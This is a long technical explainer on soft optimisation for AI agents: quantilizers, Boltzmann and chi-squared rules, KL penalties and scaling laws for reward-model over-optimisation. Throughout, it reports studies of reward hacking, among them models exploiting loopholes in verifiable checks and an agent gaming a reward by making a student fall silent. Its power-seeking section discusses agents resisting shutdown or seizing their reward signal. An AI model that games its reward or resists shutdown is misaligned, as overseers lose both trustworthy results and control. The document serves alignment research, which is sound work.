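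The estimate is also likely to be worst for actions with extreme scores, where accuracy matters most, because designers have little data on them. Suppose a designer checks 500 random actions for glitches that affect one action in 1,000. The check has a 61% chance of finding none. If the designer then concludes that the proxy is exact, the agent will take the action with the highest score, which has a glitch.

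A designer can correct the score for known errors and still choose softly. They can rank the actions by expected true utility, then draw at random from the top fraction to limit the damage from errors their beliefs don't account for.

### Leaving out the very top

If expected true utility falls at the highest scores, the agent can also skip them. With the rare glitches, an agent that skips the top 0.1% of the base distribution and draws from the next 1% gets an average true utility of 2.66, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 gets 2.43. Neither makes any action more than 100 times as likely as the base distribution does.

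Skipping the top is fairly robust to mistakes about how common the glitches are. If they are twice as common as the designer believed, the agent that skips the top still gets 2.43, and the quantilizer gets 2.19. If there are no glitches, skipping the top lowers the average only from 2.67 to 2.56. Drawing from a narrower band is less robust. An agent that skips the top 0.1% and draws from the next 0.1% gets 3.37 if the designer is right about the glitches, but nothing if they are twice as common.

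The bad actions may also lie below the top scores. Suppose that glitches still affect one action in 1,000, but each adds exactly 3 points. The expected true utility is then 2.75 at a score of 3, 2.08 at a score of 5, and 4 at a score of 7. An agent that skipped the highest scores would miss the best actions and keep many of the overrated ones.

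## What have experiments with language models and reinforcement learning shown?

Developers use soft optimisation on a large scale when they train chatbots on human feedback. They ask people which of two answers is better and train a second network, the reward model, to predict these judgements. They then use reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This score is the proxy utility. Researchers can compare it with a better measure of quality to find out when stronger selection starts to make the answers worse.

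### Why a KL penalty leads to the Boltzmann rule

For a given prompt, each complete answer is an action, and γ(a) is the probability that the original model writes answer a. The usual objective, average reward minus a KL penalty, is the free energy of Ortega and colleagues' limited agent, so the best policy is again the Boltzmann rule, with a separate Z for each prompt. If the penalty's coefficient is 0.1, then β is 10 and one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

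Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. As Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, choosing the next token by the rule would require a sum over every possible continuation of the text. Training instead moves the model towards the distribution in many small steps, and may stop while the model is still far from it. How softly the trained model chooses therefore depends on the length of training as well as on β.

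Small changes to each token add up, because the KL divergence for a whole answer is the sum of its tokens' contributions. In an answer of 200 tokens, 0.05 nats per token adds up to 10 nats (a nat is the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms). On a geometric average, each token is then about 5% more likely than under the original model, and the whole answer is about 22,000 times as likely.

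### A reward model in place of human judges

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges would take a huge number of comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true utility. They trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

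The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fit the curves:

- best-of-n: gold score = d·(A − B·d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d·(A − B·log d)

A and B are constants that depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = A/(2B) and returns to zero at twice that distance, so an agent loses all its gains at four times the peak's KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

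Bigger proxies had a smaller B and a higher peak. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 paper found no explicit law for the amount of data. The size of the language model made little difference to where the peak occurred. A model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

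Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true utility to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because with such errors the true utility keeps rising.

Most of these experiments used no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the language model reached a higher proxy score at the same KL divergence, as expected from the Boltzmann rule, but not a higher gold score. The penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, so it had the same effect as stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Their training algorithm also limited how far the model moved in each update, even without a penalty.

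Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model in KL divergence than best-of-n did for the same change in gold score. KL divergence was therefore a poor way to compare the two methods, and a KL limit that is safe for one may be too strict or too loose for the other.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same pattern in methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. When GPT-4 judges quality, the formula used for reinforcement learning fits these methods with half the error of a quadratic curve. A correction for answer length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

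### Choosing β or n from a sample

If a designer can obtain true scores for a sample of answers, they can choose the amount of selection from data. Khalaf and colleagues propose a procedure called HedgeTune:

1. Give each sampled answer a proxy score and a true score, and convert the proxy scores to percentiles.
2. For a given value of n or β, calculate how the average true score would change if selection became slightly stronger.
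3. Find the value at which this change is zero.

For soft best-of-n, step 3 is to look for the β at which proxy percentile and true score have zero covariance among the chosen answers, as in the previous section's condition for Boltzmann agents. The true scores can come from a better judge that is too expensive to use on every answer.

Suppose an answer's true score equals its proxy percentile up to the 95th percentile and is zero above it. A random answer scores 0.45 on average. The procedure recommends best-of-4, which gets 0.62, whereas best-of-50 gets only 0.07. The best Boltzmann agent has β ≈ 4.5 and gets 0.59. A quantilizer tuned on the same sample would get 0.69 with q = 0.31. It does better here because it avoids answers with low proxy scores without favouring the top 5% over other high-scoring ones.

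Step 3 has a unique answer only if the true score has a single peak. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for any bounded true score and several selection rules, including best-of-n and the Boltzmann rule, the average true score has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. The theorem needs a further condition. Suppose the true score is 1 between the 50th and 80th percentiles and above the 99th, and 0 elsewhere. A Boltzmann agent's average true score then rises from 0.31 at β = 0 to 0.37 at β = 2, falls to 0.19 at β = 15 and rises to 0.99 at β = 500. The theorem holds for best-of-n and the Boltzmann rule if the average true score at each percentile has at most one turning point as the percentile increases, which a designer can check roughly by plotting the sample.

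Khalaf and colleagues first tested their method on 60,000 answers to one prompt, using a proxy they had deliberately made wrong for the top answers. Even when the error affected only the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen β had a true score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n from n ≈ 50 onwards. At n = 50, ordinary best-of-n picks an answer from the faulty 5% about 92% of the time.

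Khalaf and colleagues' second test used reward models with naturally occurring errors. They trained small proxies on up to 80,000 preferences from a larger gold model, in some cases with 25% of the labels wrong, and applied them to 800 prompts with 12,600 stored answers each. Where the gold score under best-of-n peaked and then fell, soft best-of-n with a suitable β stayed at the peak. Where the proxy was wrong throughout, the best β was 0. These results show that a good β existed, but they found it using the gold scores, and a designer without true scores would not know which β to choose.

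They also propose a variant called best-of-Poisson, which picks a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, draws that many answers and takes the one with the highest proxy score. For uniform scores, it needs at most 0.007 nats more than a Boltzmann agent with the same average score. No answer becomes more than μ + 1 times as likely as under the base model, and μ + 1 is also the average number of draws, so the earlier cost bound still applies.

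All these methods only select among answers that the base model writes, so they cannot move very far from it. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows that selecting whole answers becomes inefficient when they are made of many independent parts. Suppose an answer has 20 parts, each good with probability one half. In the best of four complete answers, about 61% of the parts are good on average. Choosing the best of four attempts at each part raises this to 94%. This generates the same amount of text but moves more than ten times as far from the base model in KL divergence. Reinforcement learning can also improve every part at once, so it can move much further than selection among a few complete answers.

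### A chi-squared rule for selecting answers

The number of draws in best-of-n determines both how good the available answers are and how strongly the agent exploits the proxy's errors. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses these two effects separately. Let ε be the proxy's root-mean-square error on answers from the base model. Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely as it is under the base model, so the mean squared error among its chosen answers is at most n·ε², and the average error is at most √n·ε. With ε = 0.05, this limit is 0.16 for 10 draws and 0.5 for 100. Huang and colleagues prove that some reward models cause losses that grow at this rate.

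The alternative is the order-2 rule, whose density ratio rises linearly above a threshold. The agent draws a batch of answers, calculates the threshold from their scores, and uses rejection sampling. Its average error is at most √(1 + χ²)·ε for any number of draws, so more draws cannot weaken the guarantee beyond a fixed level. The rule also needs far fewer draws than the Boltzmann rule. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty coefficient is 0.1, its largest density ratio is at most 11, compared with up to 22,000 for the Boltzmann rule.

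Huang and colleagues compared the order-2 rule with best-of-8,192 on questions with known answers. The table shows the percentage gain in accuracy over the base model, Phi-3-Mini, on GSM8K, a set of elementary-school maths problems.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | Chi-squared rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 ± 1.1 | 0.9 ± 0.9 |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | 4.1 ± 1.1 | 5.6 ± 0.9 |
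| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | 12.1 ± 1.0 | 12.0 ± 0.9 |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 12.4 ± 0.9 |

The chi-squared rule prevented the loss with the weakest reward model but had no advantage with the two strongest. Many of the differences on this and the other tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the chi-squared rule, because Huang and colleagues used its best penalty coefficient but kept best-of-n at 8,192 draws. A well-chosen smaller n would have avoided at least part of the loss.

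They suggest that right-or-wrong questions are an easy case for best-of-n. The ideal policy draws evenly from the correct answers, so all its density ratios are the same, and limiting the largest ratio is no more restrictive than limiting the average. They expect the two limits to differ more on tasks such as judging whole proofs.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps best-of-n but lowers the score of answers that are atypical for the base model, since the reward model is least reliable on those answers. This corrects the proxy before selection, much like the Bayesian adjustment in the previous section.

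### Setting the penalty from a correlation

The chi-squared divergence can also serve as a penalty during training. *Correlated Proxies* uses the correlation r between proxy and true reward under the base policy to calculate how strong the penalty should be.

To see how this works, measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus a remainder with variance 1 − r², which is uncorrelated with the true reward under that policy. Optimising the proxy can raise this remainder by at most √((1 − r²)·χ²), by the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as before. Therefore

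gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)·χ²)].

The recommended penalty follows directly: √χ² times the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). A better proxy needs a weaker penalty.

For a proxy with r = 0.8 and normally distributed scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.2 raises the proxy by 1.40 standard deviations and has √χ² = 2. The formula then guarantees a gain of 0.25 standard deviations in true reward. At q = 0.1 it no longer guarantees any gain. If both rewards were jointly normal, the true reward would actually rise by 1.12 standard deviations at q = 0.2 and 1.40 at q = 0.1, so the guaranteed gain can be far below the actual one.

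*Correlated Proxies* tests such penalties in five environments. One is human-feedback training, with a large reward model as the true reward. In the other four, an agent controls traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin doses or a tomato-watering robot. Each proxy reward fails in a different way. For example, the traffic proxy is the average speed of all vehicles, and an agent that maximises it blocks the on-ramps so that cars already on the motorway can drive fast.

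The tests also compare two measures of distance from the base policy. The usual KL penalty compares the probabilities of actions in each situation. The alternative compares occupancy measures, which describe how often the agent reaches each situation and what it does there. An agent that always gives slightly less insulin than usual, to save money, stays close to normal behaviour at each dose, but the patient's glucose level drifts far outside the healthy range. Only the second measure detects this drift. For a chatbot that writes a single answer, the two measures are the same.

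The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
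| Human feedback | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as on actions | 16.94 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, the agent did worse than its base policy in every environment. In the glucose task, what was compared mattered far more than which divergence was used. Replacing KL with chi-squared made a large difference only in the tomato world. In human-feedback training, the difference was smaller than the variation among KL runs. In a further pandemic test that compared situations but not actions, KL had the higher median, −10.24 against −10.68.

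Each figure is for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a designer could not identify that strength from the proxy alone. However, chi-squared penalties on occupancy also worked over a wider range of strengths than penalties on actions, so a designer who has to guess the strength is more likely to succeed with an occupancy penalty.

### Has anyone tested quantilizers directly?

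No one appears to have tested quantilization directly on language models. A test would be easy to run on the stored answers from these experiments, which number 12,600 or 20,000 per prompt. An experimenter could rank the answers by proxy score, draw at random from the top 1%, and compare the result with best-of-100, which has the same limit on its density ratio.

Besides Carey's three games, there is a direct comparison of softmax and quantilising agents in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, where agents move between tiles on a small simulated grid. One, two or four goal tiles have a true reward of 0.9, and one faulty tile shows a reward of 1 but has a true reward of 0. After a million steps, a standard maximising agent had spent almost all its time on the faulty tile. The softmax agent got a slightly higher true reward than the maximiser but a lower observed reward.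 The quantilising agent's observed reward was close to the maximiser's, and its true reward was much higher, though it varied a lot.

The advantage depends on how many good tiles score about as well as the faulty one. An agent that chooses among the high-scoring tiles with equal probability averages 0.72 with four goal tiles but 0.45 with one. The best threshold for "high-scoring" also changed with the number of goal tiles.

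### Training reasoning models without a KL penalty

Developers often use verifiable rewards to train models to reason. A program checks the final answer or runs the model's code against tests. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe for such training, has no KL penalty in its objective, and *UloRL* (2025) follows DAPO in leaving it out. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), recent work of this kind has generally removed the penalty to let models move further from their original versions, though the developers of Kimi kept it to make training more stable.

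If the program's check is always right, the proxy equals the true utility and a penalty can only hold the model back. But a model may pass the check by exploiting a loophole.

DAPO still limits each update. According to *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), once a token is 28% more likely than under a recent version of the model, further increases add nothing to the training objective. The limit moves with the model, though, because it is measured from that recent version. Twenty successive increases of 28% would make a token about 140 times as likely, so the limit slows the model's drift from the original but doesn't cap the total.

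In theory, restoring the KL penalty would do little to stop a model from exploiting loopholes when rewards are all-or-nothing. A correct solution and a successful hack both earn 1, so the Boltzmann rule multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, e^β. Suppose the original model solves a problem in 20% of attempts, hacks the check in 1% and fails in the rest. The ideal policy hacks in 4.6% of attempts at β = 5, and this rises only to 4.8% as β goes to infinity. Hacks make up one in 21 accepted answers at any β.

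In one condition of a matching experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a KL penalty made hacking less common. Adding one with a coefficient of 0.3 removed this benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The paper concludes that the penalty holds the model to its original mix of accepted answers, which helps only if that mix is better than the one training would produce without the penalty.

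Other experiments found that the KL penalty did not prevent hacking. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) first trained models to imitate human answers, then used reinforcement learning on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. The hacking rate stayed above 96% with every KL penalty tested. A method that also trains a discriminator, a network that gives feedback on how human-like the output is, reduced the rate to 1%. According to the paper, hacked programs can reuse many of the same tokens and local patterns as honest ones, so the KL divergence stays low. The high hacking rate under the KL penalty could also mean that most of the model's accepted answers were already hacks before reinforcement learning, or that training never reached the Boltzmann ideal.

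*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the same result when another language model acted as judge. The researchers varied the penalty coefficient from 0 to 0.1, and a stronger judge found similar reward hacking at every setting. But a coefficient of 0.1 corresponds to β = 10 if training doesn't rescale the reward, so the experiment provides little evidence about much stronger penalties.

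These results are consistent with the human-feedback experiment in *Correlated Proxies*, where training without a penalty cut the true reward from 16.4 to 9.2. A penalty or early stopping can keep the agent away from the extreme scores of a learned reward model, whereas an all-or-nothing check has no extreme scores to avoid.

*Gradient Regularization* uses a different kind of limit, which leaves the model free to move away from the original. It penalises large gradients, on the premise that the gradient, the signal used to update the network, grows as reward hacking begins. In tests with a small model on maths problems, the penalty prevented the model from hacking a language-model judge. Without it, the model kept improving on easy questions but got worse on hard ones.

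The original model's rate of hacking may matter more than the penalty. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gave eight off-the-shelf models a proxy reward that they could exploit, and only two learned to exploit it during reinforcement learning. After preliminary training on examples that included hacks, models that had not done so before also began to exploit it, though the Qwen3 models did so more slowly than others.

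## What happens over many decisions, or when the base distribution is wrong?

A quantilizer's cost bound covers a single decision and assumes a trustworthy base distribution, but a working agent makes many decisions, and its base distribution is usually a learned imitation of people. The density ratios multiply across decisions, and errors in the imitation can assign ordinary probability to behaviour that people would never show.

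### Ten cautious steps in a row

Suppose an agent makes ten decisions in a row and quantilizes each at q = 0.1. No single action is more than ten times as likely as under the base distribution, but a sequence of ten can be ten billion times as likely. For example, a series of ten trades might corner a market, and at each step one human trader in ten would make the required trade. Human traders would complete the series one time in ten billion, but the quantilizer would complete it every time if each trade had the highest score available.

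The agent can instead quantilize once, over whole ten-step plans. It then corners the market at most one time in a billion, but it selects less strongly for a high score. The table compares several rules when each step's score follows a standard normal distribution and a plan's score is the sum of its steps' scores.

| Rule | Average total score | KL divergence | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
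| Quantilize each step, q = 0.1 | 17.5 | 23 | 10 billion |
| Quantilize the whole plan, q = 0.1 | 5.5 | 2.3 | 10 |
| Quantilize each step, q = 0.79 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 10 |
| Boltzmann rule, β = 0.68 | 6.8 | 2.3 | no limit |

Quantilizing each of ten steps at q = 0.79 has about the same limit as quantilizing the whole plan at q = 0.1, because 0.79¹⁰ ≈ 0.1. Either way, a plan can become at most about 10 times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilizing each step scores lower because it discards poor actions at every step, even in plans that are good overall. The factor of 10 for whole plans holds only if the agent plans once. If it quantilizes a new plan every morning, the factors for each day multiply.

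KL divergence adds over steps, while density ratios multiply. Ten steps at 2.3 nats each total 23 nats, about the natural logarithm of ten billion. An agent following the Boltzmann rule can choose step by step or all at once with the same result, as long as scores add up and no choice affects later options. The factor exp(βU) for the whole plan is then the product of the factors for its steps, so the same β applies to both.

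Repetition is less of a problem when each decision causes its own harm and doesn't affect later ones. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 then causes at most ten times as much expected harm as people would at each step, and so at most ten times as much in total. But the chance of a disaster still grows with the number of decisions. If people cause a disaster in one decision out of a million, the agent may do so in one out of 100,000. Over 100,000 decisions, that rate gives a 63% chance of at least one disaster, compared with about 10% for people.

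### Limiting the time spent in each state

Vanessa Kosoy's quantilal control extends quantilization to decisions that affect each other. It uses a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Kosoy assumes that each state carries a hidden, non-negative penalty, and that penalties add up over time with the same discounting as the reward. The designer knows only an upper limit, η, on the average penalty under the base policy.

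The best policy can then be found by asking where an adversary would place the penalties. The adversary puts the whole penalty on the state whose share of the agent's time has grown most relative to the base policy. The agent should therefore maximise

average reward − η · (largest ratio of its time in a state to the base policy's time there).

This ratio doesn't multiply with every step, because it compares the time spent in each state and not the probabilities of whole sequences.

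Suppose a robot can move freely between three rooms with rewards 0, 1 and 2, and people spend 90%, 9% and 1% of their time in them. With a largest ratio of 10, the robot spends 90% of its time in the second room and 10% in the third, for an average reward of 1.1. If η = 0.05, its guaranteed true reward is 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6. For the base policy, the guarantee is 0.11 − 0.05 = 0.06. If the robot always stays in the third room, the ratio is 100 and the guarantee falls to 2 − 5 = −3.

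In this example the robot draws from the top tenth of the base policy's time, as an ordinary quantilizer would. This isn't always possible, because an agent may have to pass through poor states to reach good ones. Kosoy shows that with geometric discounting, where each later step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, the agent can follow a best policy using only one set of action probabilities per state and no memory of the past. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, this one may have to choose at random. An algorithm based on linear programming finds it in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than maximising.

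The algorithm needs a model of the environment and the frequency with which the base policy visits each state. The penalty must also depend only on the state. Opening a gas tap and lighting a match are harmless separately but dangerous together, so the state has to record whether the gas is on. Including the complete history in the state would cover every such combination, but the ratios would then be those of whole sequences again.

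### A reward signal that is wrong in a few states

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* also applies randomisation to states. Its simplest quantilising agent explores until it has seen every state, picks one at random from those that show a reward of at least δ, and stays there. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that a fraction f of the states show a false reward, and that good states are so common that at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states reach any threshold δ. The agent then picks a faulty state with probability at most f/(1 − δ), and otherwise earns at least δ. Its average true reward is therefore at least

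δ · (1 − f/(1 − δ)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √f, which guarantees a reward of (1 − √f)². If one state in 1,000 is faulty, the agent loses at most about 0.06 of the maximum reward of 1. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximises the observed reward can lose nearly all of it.

The paper also shows why it matters what the agent randomises over. Suppose that 99 of 100 actions lead to a faulty state with an apparent reward of 1, and the last action leads to a good state with a slightly lower one. A softmax agent that starts from a uniform distribution over actions spends nearly all its time in the faulty state at any temperature, because it counts the 99 actions separately even though, like the red and blue buses, they are the same option. The quantilising agent randomises over the two states instead, so it picks each half the time.

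Drawing at random from high-reward policies would be no safer, since they may all collect their reward from the same faulty state. A more general version of the agent therefore draws from policies that earn their rewards in separate groups of states. This version would have to evaluate every possible policy, and the paper presents it only as a theoretical construction. The guarantee for this version is also weak when the agent must spend much of its time travelling between rewarding states.

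In the previous section's grid experiment, one of 25 tiles was faulty, so the formula recommends δ = 0.8. With four good tiles, this threshold gave an average true reward of 0.77, compared with 0.11 for softmax. With one good tile, it gave 0.05, hardly more than softmax's 0.03, while a threshold of 0.2 gave 0.38. The formula assumes that good states are common, but most tiles in this grid had a reward of 0.1.

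### When ordinary behaviour is a poor starting point

A quantilizer can work only if some harmless actions score well and are reasonably common under the base distribution. Stuart Armstrong points out that if every high-scoring action is harmful, no choice of q helps, because the proxy is bad. A base distribution drawn from human behaviour also includes human faults. If one salesperson in twenty misleads customers and those salespeople sell the most, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 misleads customers every time.

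Armstrong suggests arranging the task so that good options exist. If the task is to make a paperclip, the designers could cap the AI's utility at one paperclip and leave steel, simple machines and manipulator arms within reach. People would then know of at least one safe plan with a high score, and many similar plans would probably be safe too. The cap makes the best score easy to determine, so the agent could draw from all plans that score within some percentage of it. But like a satisficer that samples from the base distribution, this rule has no fixed limit on its density ratios.

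The base distribution can also be harmless but useless. Taylor gives the example of an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not by the methods people use. If it learns to imitate people, it will usually fail to solve the puzzle. Suppose the imitation fills each of 50 empty squares correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. It then completes the puzzle about one time in 70,000, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so at most about one time in 7,000. Solving it reliably requires a q of about 1/70,000, which allows harmful actions to become up to 70,000 times as likely as under the base distribution.

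A limit on the KL divergence is less restrictive. At the same effective share of 10%, it allows the agent to solve the puzzle 26% of the time. But the agent would find these solutions by its own methods, which may not be human-like. This hardly matters for Sudoku, but it matters for a task such as running a company, where the reason for using a human base distribution was to stay with methods that people already trust.

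### Staying close to an imitation of people

An imitation can also be too permissive. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies agents with a limited KL divergence from a learned imitator. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1% because it was trained on too little data to rule the action out. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from it, and the KL divergence of people from the imitator is only about 0.01. But the agent's KL divergence from people is infinite, because it sometimes takes an action they never take. Training an imitator makes only the divergence of people from the imitator small, so a KL penalty on the agent does not keep it close to people.

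Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealised imitator. This imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives simpler ones more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of program length. The argument has three steps:

1. Take any hypothesis that fits the data. Change it so that people behave as before until some unprecedented event, and from then on pursue the agent's reward as effectively as possible.
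2. No past data can distinguish the two hypotheses. If the change takes 100 bits to describe, the new hypothesis keeps at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the weight of the original.
3. An agent can wait for the event and then pursue its reward. Its KL divergence from the imitator over its whole lifetime is at most about 100 bits, or 69 nats. Spread over 10,000 later actions, this is 0.007 nats per action.

More data hardly helps, because the agent only needs an event that is simple to describe and has not happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. If near-maximal reward requires something dangerous, such as taking control of the reward signal, the designer needs a strict limit on the lifetime total.

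The KL divergence is an average, so even a limit of 7 nats would let the agent make this switch about one time in ten. A quantilizer over whole plans protects better against it. If the imitator assigns the switch a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes it at most ten times as likely, which is still negligible. However, the theorem gives only a lower limit on the imitator's probability, and a real imitator may assign the switch a much higher one. Quantilizing step by step would also lose this protection.

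### A teacher who says nothing

To test the idea, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a text conversation. The language model Mixtral, without further training, wrote the student's lines and served as the agent's base model. A second network rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the agent's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

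The agent had a KL limit of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. Cohen and colleagues built this limit into the network because a fixed penalty per token either stopped the agent from learning or had little effect once it found a high-reward strategy.

With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to reply with silence, which counts as neutral and scores 0.5 each time. The agent used much of its allowance in the first few turns. Once a conversation is silent, more silence is likely under the base model, so staying silent uses few additional nats. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it could not make silence certain but still made it much more likely.

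Lengthening the conversations while keeping the same total limit did not weaken the effect. Empty messages were about as frequent as in shorter conversations with a limit of 10 nats, and more frequent with a limit of 20. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it chose the untrained base model's over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

With a KL limit of 10 nats, an agent can make a behaviour certain only if the base model produces it in at least one in e¹⁰ (about 22,000) conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that real teachers would keep silent that often when a student says something like "I didn't want to bother you." They did not check this in Mixtral's training data, so the claim that the base model overestimates such behaviour rests on their judgement. The experiment shows that an agent can exploit a simple pattern in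 its base model with only a small KL divergence from that model. It doesn't test the prediction about unprecedented events, and the behaviour it produced, a teacher staying silent, is not catastrophic.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of still-plausible hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses assign an action 1%, 0.1% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

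If the true description of people's behaviour is in the set, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than people do. An agent's KL divergence from people is then at most its KL divergence from the imitator. The same holds for density ratios, so a quantilizer's cost bound would still hold if this imitator replaced people as the base distribution. The requests for help become rare over time, although the agent may refuse to act in unfamiliar situations.

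Nobody knows how to build such an imitator efficiently. One could train several models and use the lowest probability that any of them assigns, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the same possibility might be missing from all the models.

### Do soft agents still seek power?

An agent with almost any goal can use money, influence or more time before someone switches it off, so it has an incentive to seek them. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that softer choice often does not weaken this incentive.

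Their simplest example comes from Pac-Man. The player can die at once, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Dying is the best outcome in only two of the six possible orders. The table shows how likely different agents are to die when the base distribution is uniform.

| Utility of dying | Maximiser | Boltzmann, β = 1 | Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | Boltzmann, β = 0.05 |
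|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 99.3% | 66.7% | 41.9% |
| 5 | 0% | 0.7% | 33.3% | 32.6% |
| 0 | 0% | 0.005% | 0% | 25.4% |

The probability of death averages one third in each column, so every agent survives two times in three if all six orders are equally likely. Softness only reduces the differences between the orders. The softest agent in the table is more likely to survive than to die under every order, because two of the three outcomes involve survival and even a random draw would pick one of them two times in three.

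Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule retargetable if rearranging the utilities can redirect the agent from one group of outcomes to another. Suppose staying alive leads to 500 times as many outcomes as dying, and these contain 500 copies of the smaller group. Then the rearrangements that make survival the likelier choice outnumber those that make death likelier by at least 500 to 1. They prove this for any rule whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the available options. Such rules include maximisers, Boltzmann agents, satisficers, best-of-n with uniform draws, quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, and even agents that minimise utility.

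The theorem does not cover a quantilizer with a human base distribution, because rearranging the utilities does not rearrange the base probabilities, so the counting argument fails. Suppose an agent can accept being switched off or resist in one of two ways, and the base distribution gives each way of resisting a probability of one in 100,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 resists at most one time in 5,000, whatever the utilities are. The base distribution also makes a Boltzmann agent less likely to resist, but how much less depends on the utilities. If they are 10, 5 and 0 in some order, as before, a Boltzmann agent with β = 1 resists up to 18% of the time. A human base distribution still includes some power-seeking, since ordinary people also seek money and influence, and that power-seeking can grow over many decisions.

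The theorem also counts utility functions without determining which ones training is likely to produce, and developers do not choose goals at random from all rearrangements. "Seeking power" here means keeping many outcomes within reach, which includes a robot's harmless effort not to break down. Turner and Tadepalli state that their results do not prove that people will build misaligned AI that seeks power, but they expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable. Their example is the game Montezuma's Revenge, where a learning algorithm that never gets out of the first room cannot be redirected to treasure elsewhere, whatever the reward.

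### Aiming for a range

Another approach is to give the agent a target that it can fully meet. Jobst Heitzig and colleagues work on agents with an aspiration, a range within which the expected result should fall. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes an algorithm for such agents. With a single criterion, the agent works out the lowest and highest expected result that each action can lead to, then shifts its target range to fit each action and shrinks it if necessary.

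Suppose the target is an expected score between 4 and 6. One action can lead to anything from 0 to 5, and another to anything from 7 to 10. The agent narrows each range until it is as wide as the target and as close to it as possible, which gives 3 to 5 and 7 to 9. Neither range fits the target alone, but taking the first action 75% of the time and the second 25% of the time gives a range of 4 to 6. After each step, the agent carries a suitable target forward to the next state.

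The agent has no reason to push for the highest possible score, where the proxy may be least reliable. But an average of 5 can come from a coin toss between 0 and 10, so the target doesn't exclude extreme outcomes. A modest target also doesn't prevent conflict, because an agent that aims for only a fixed number of paperclips may still decide that the surest way to get them is to stop people from interfering.

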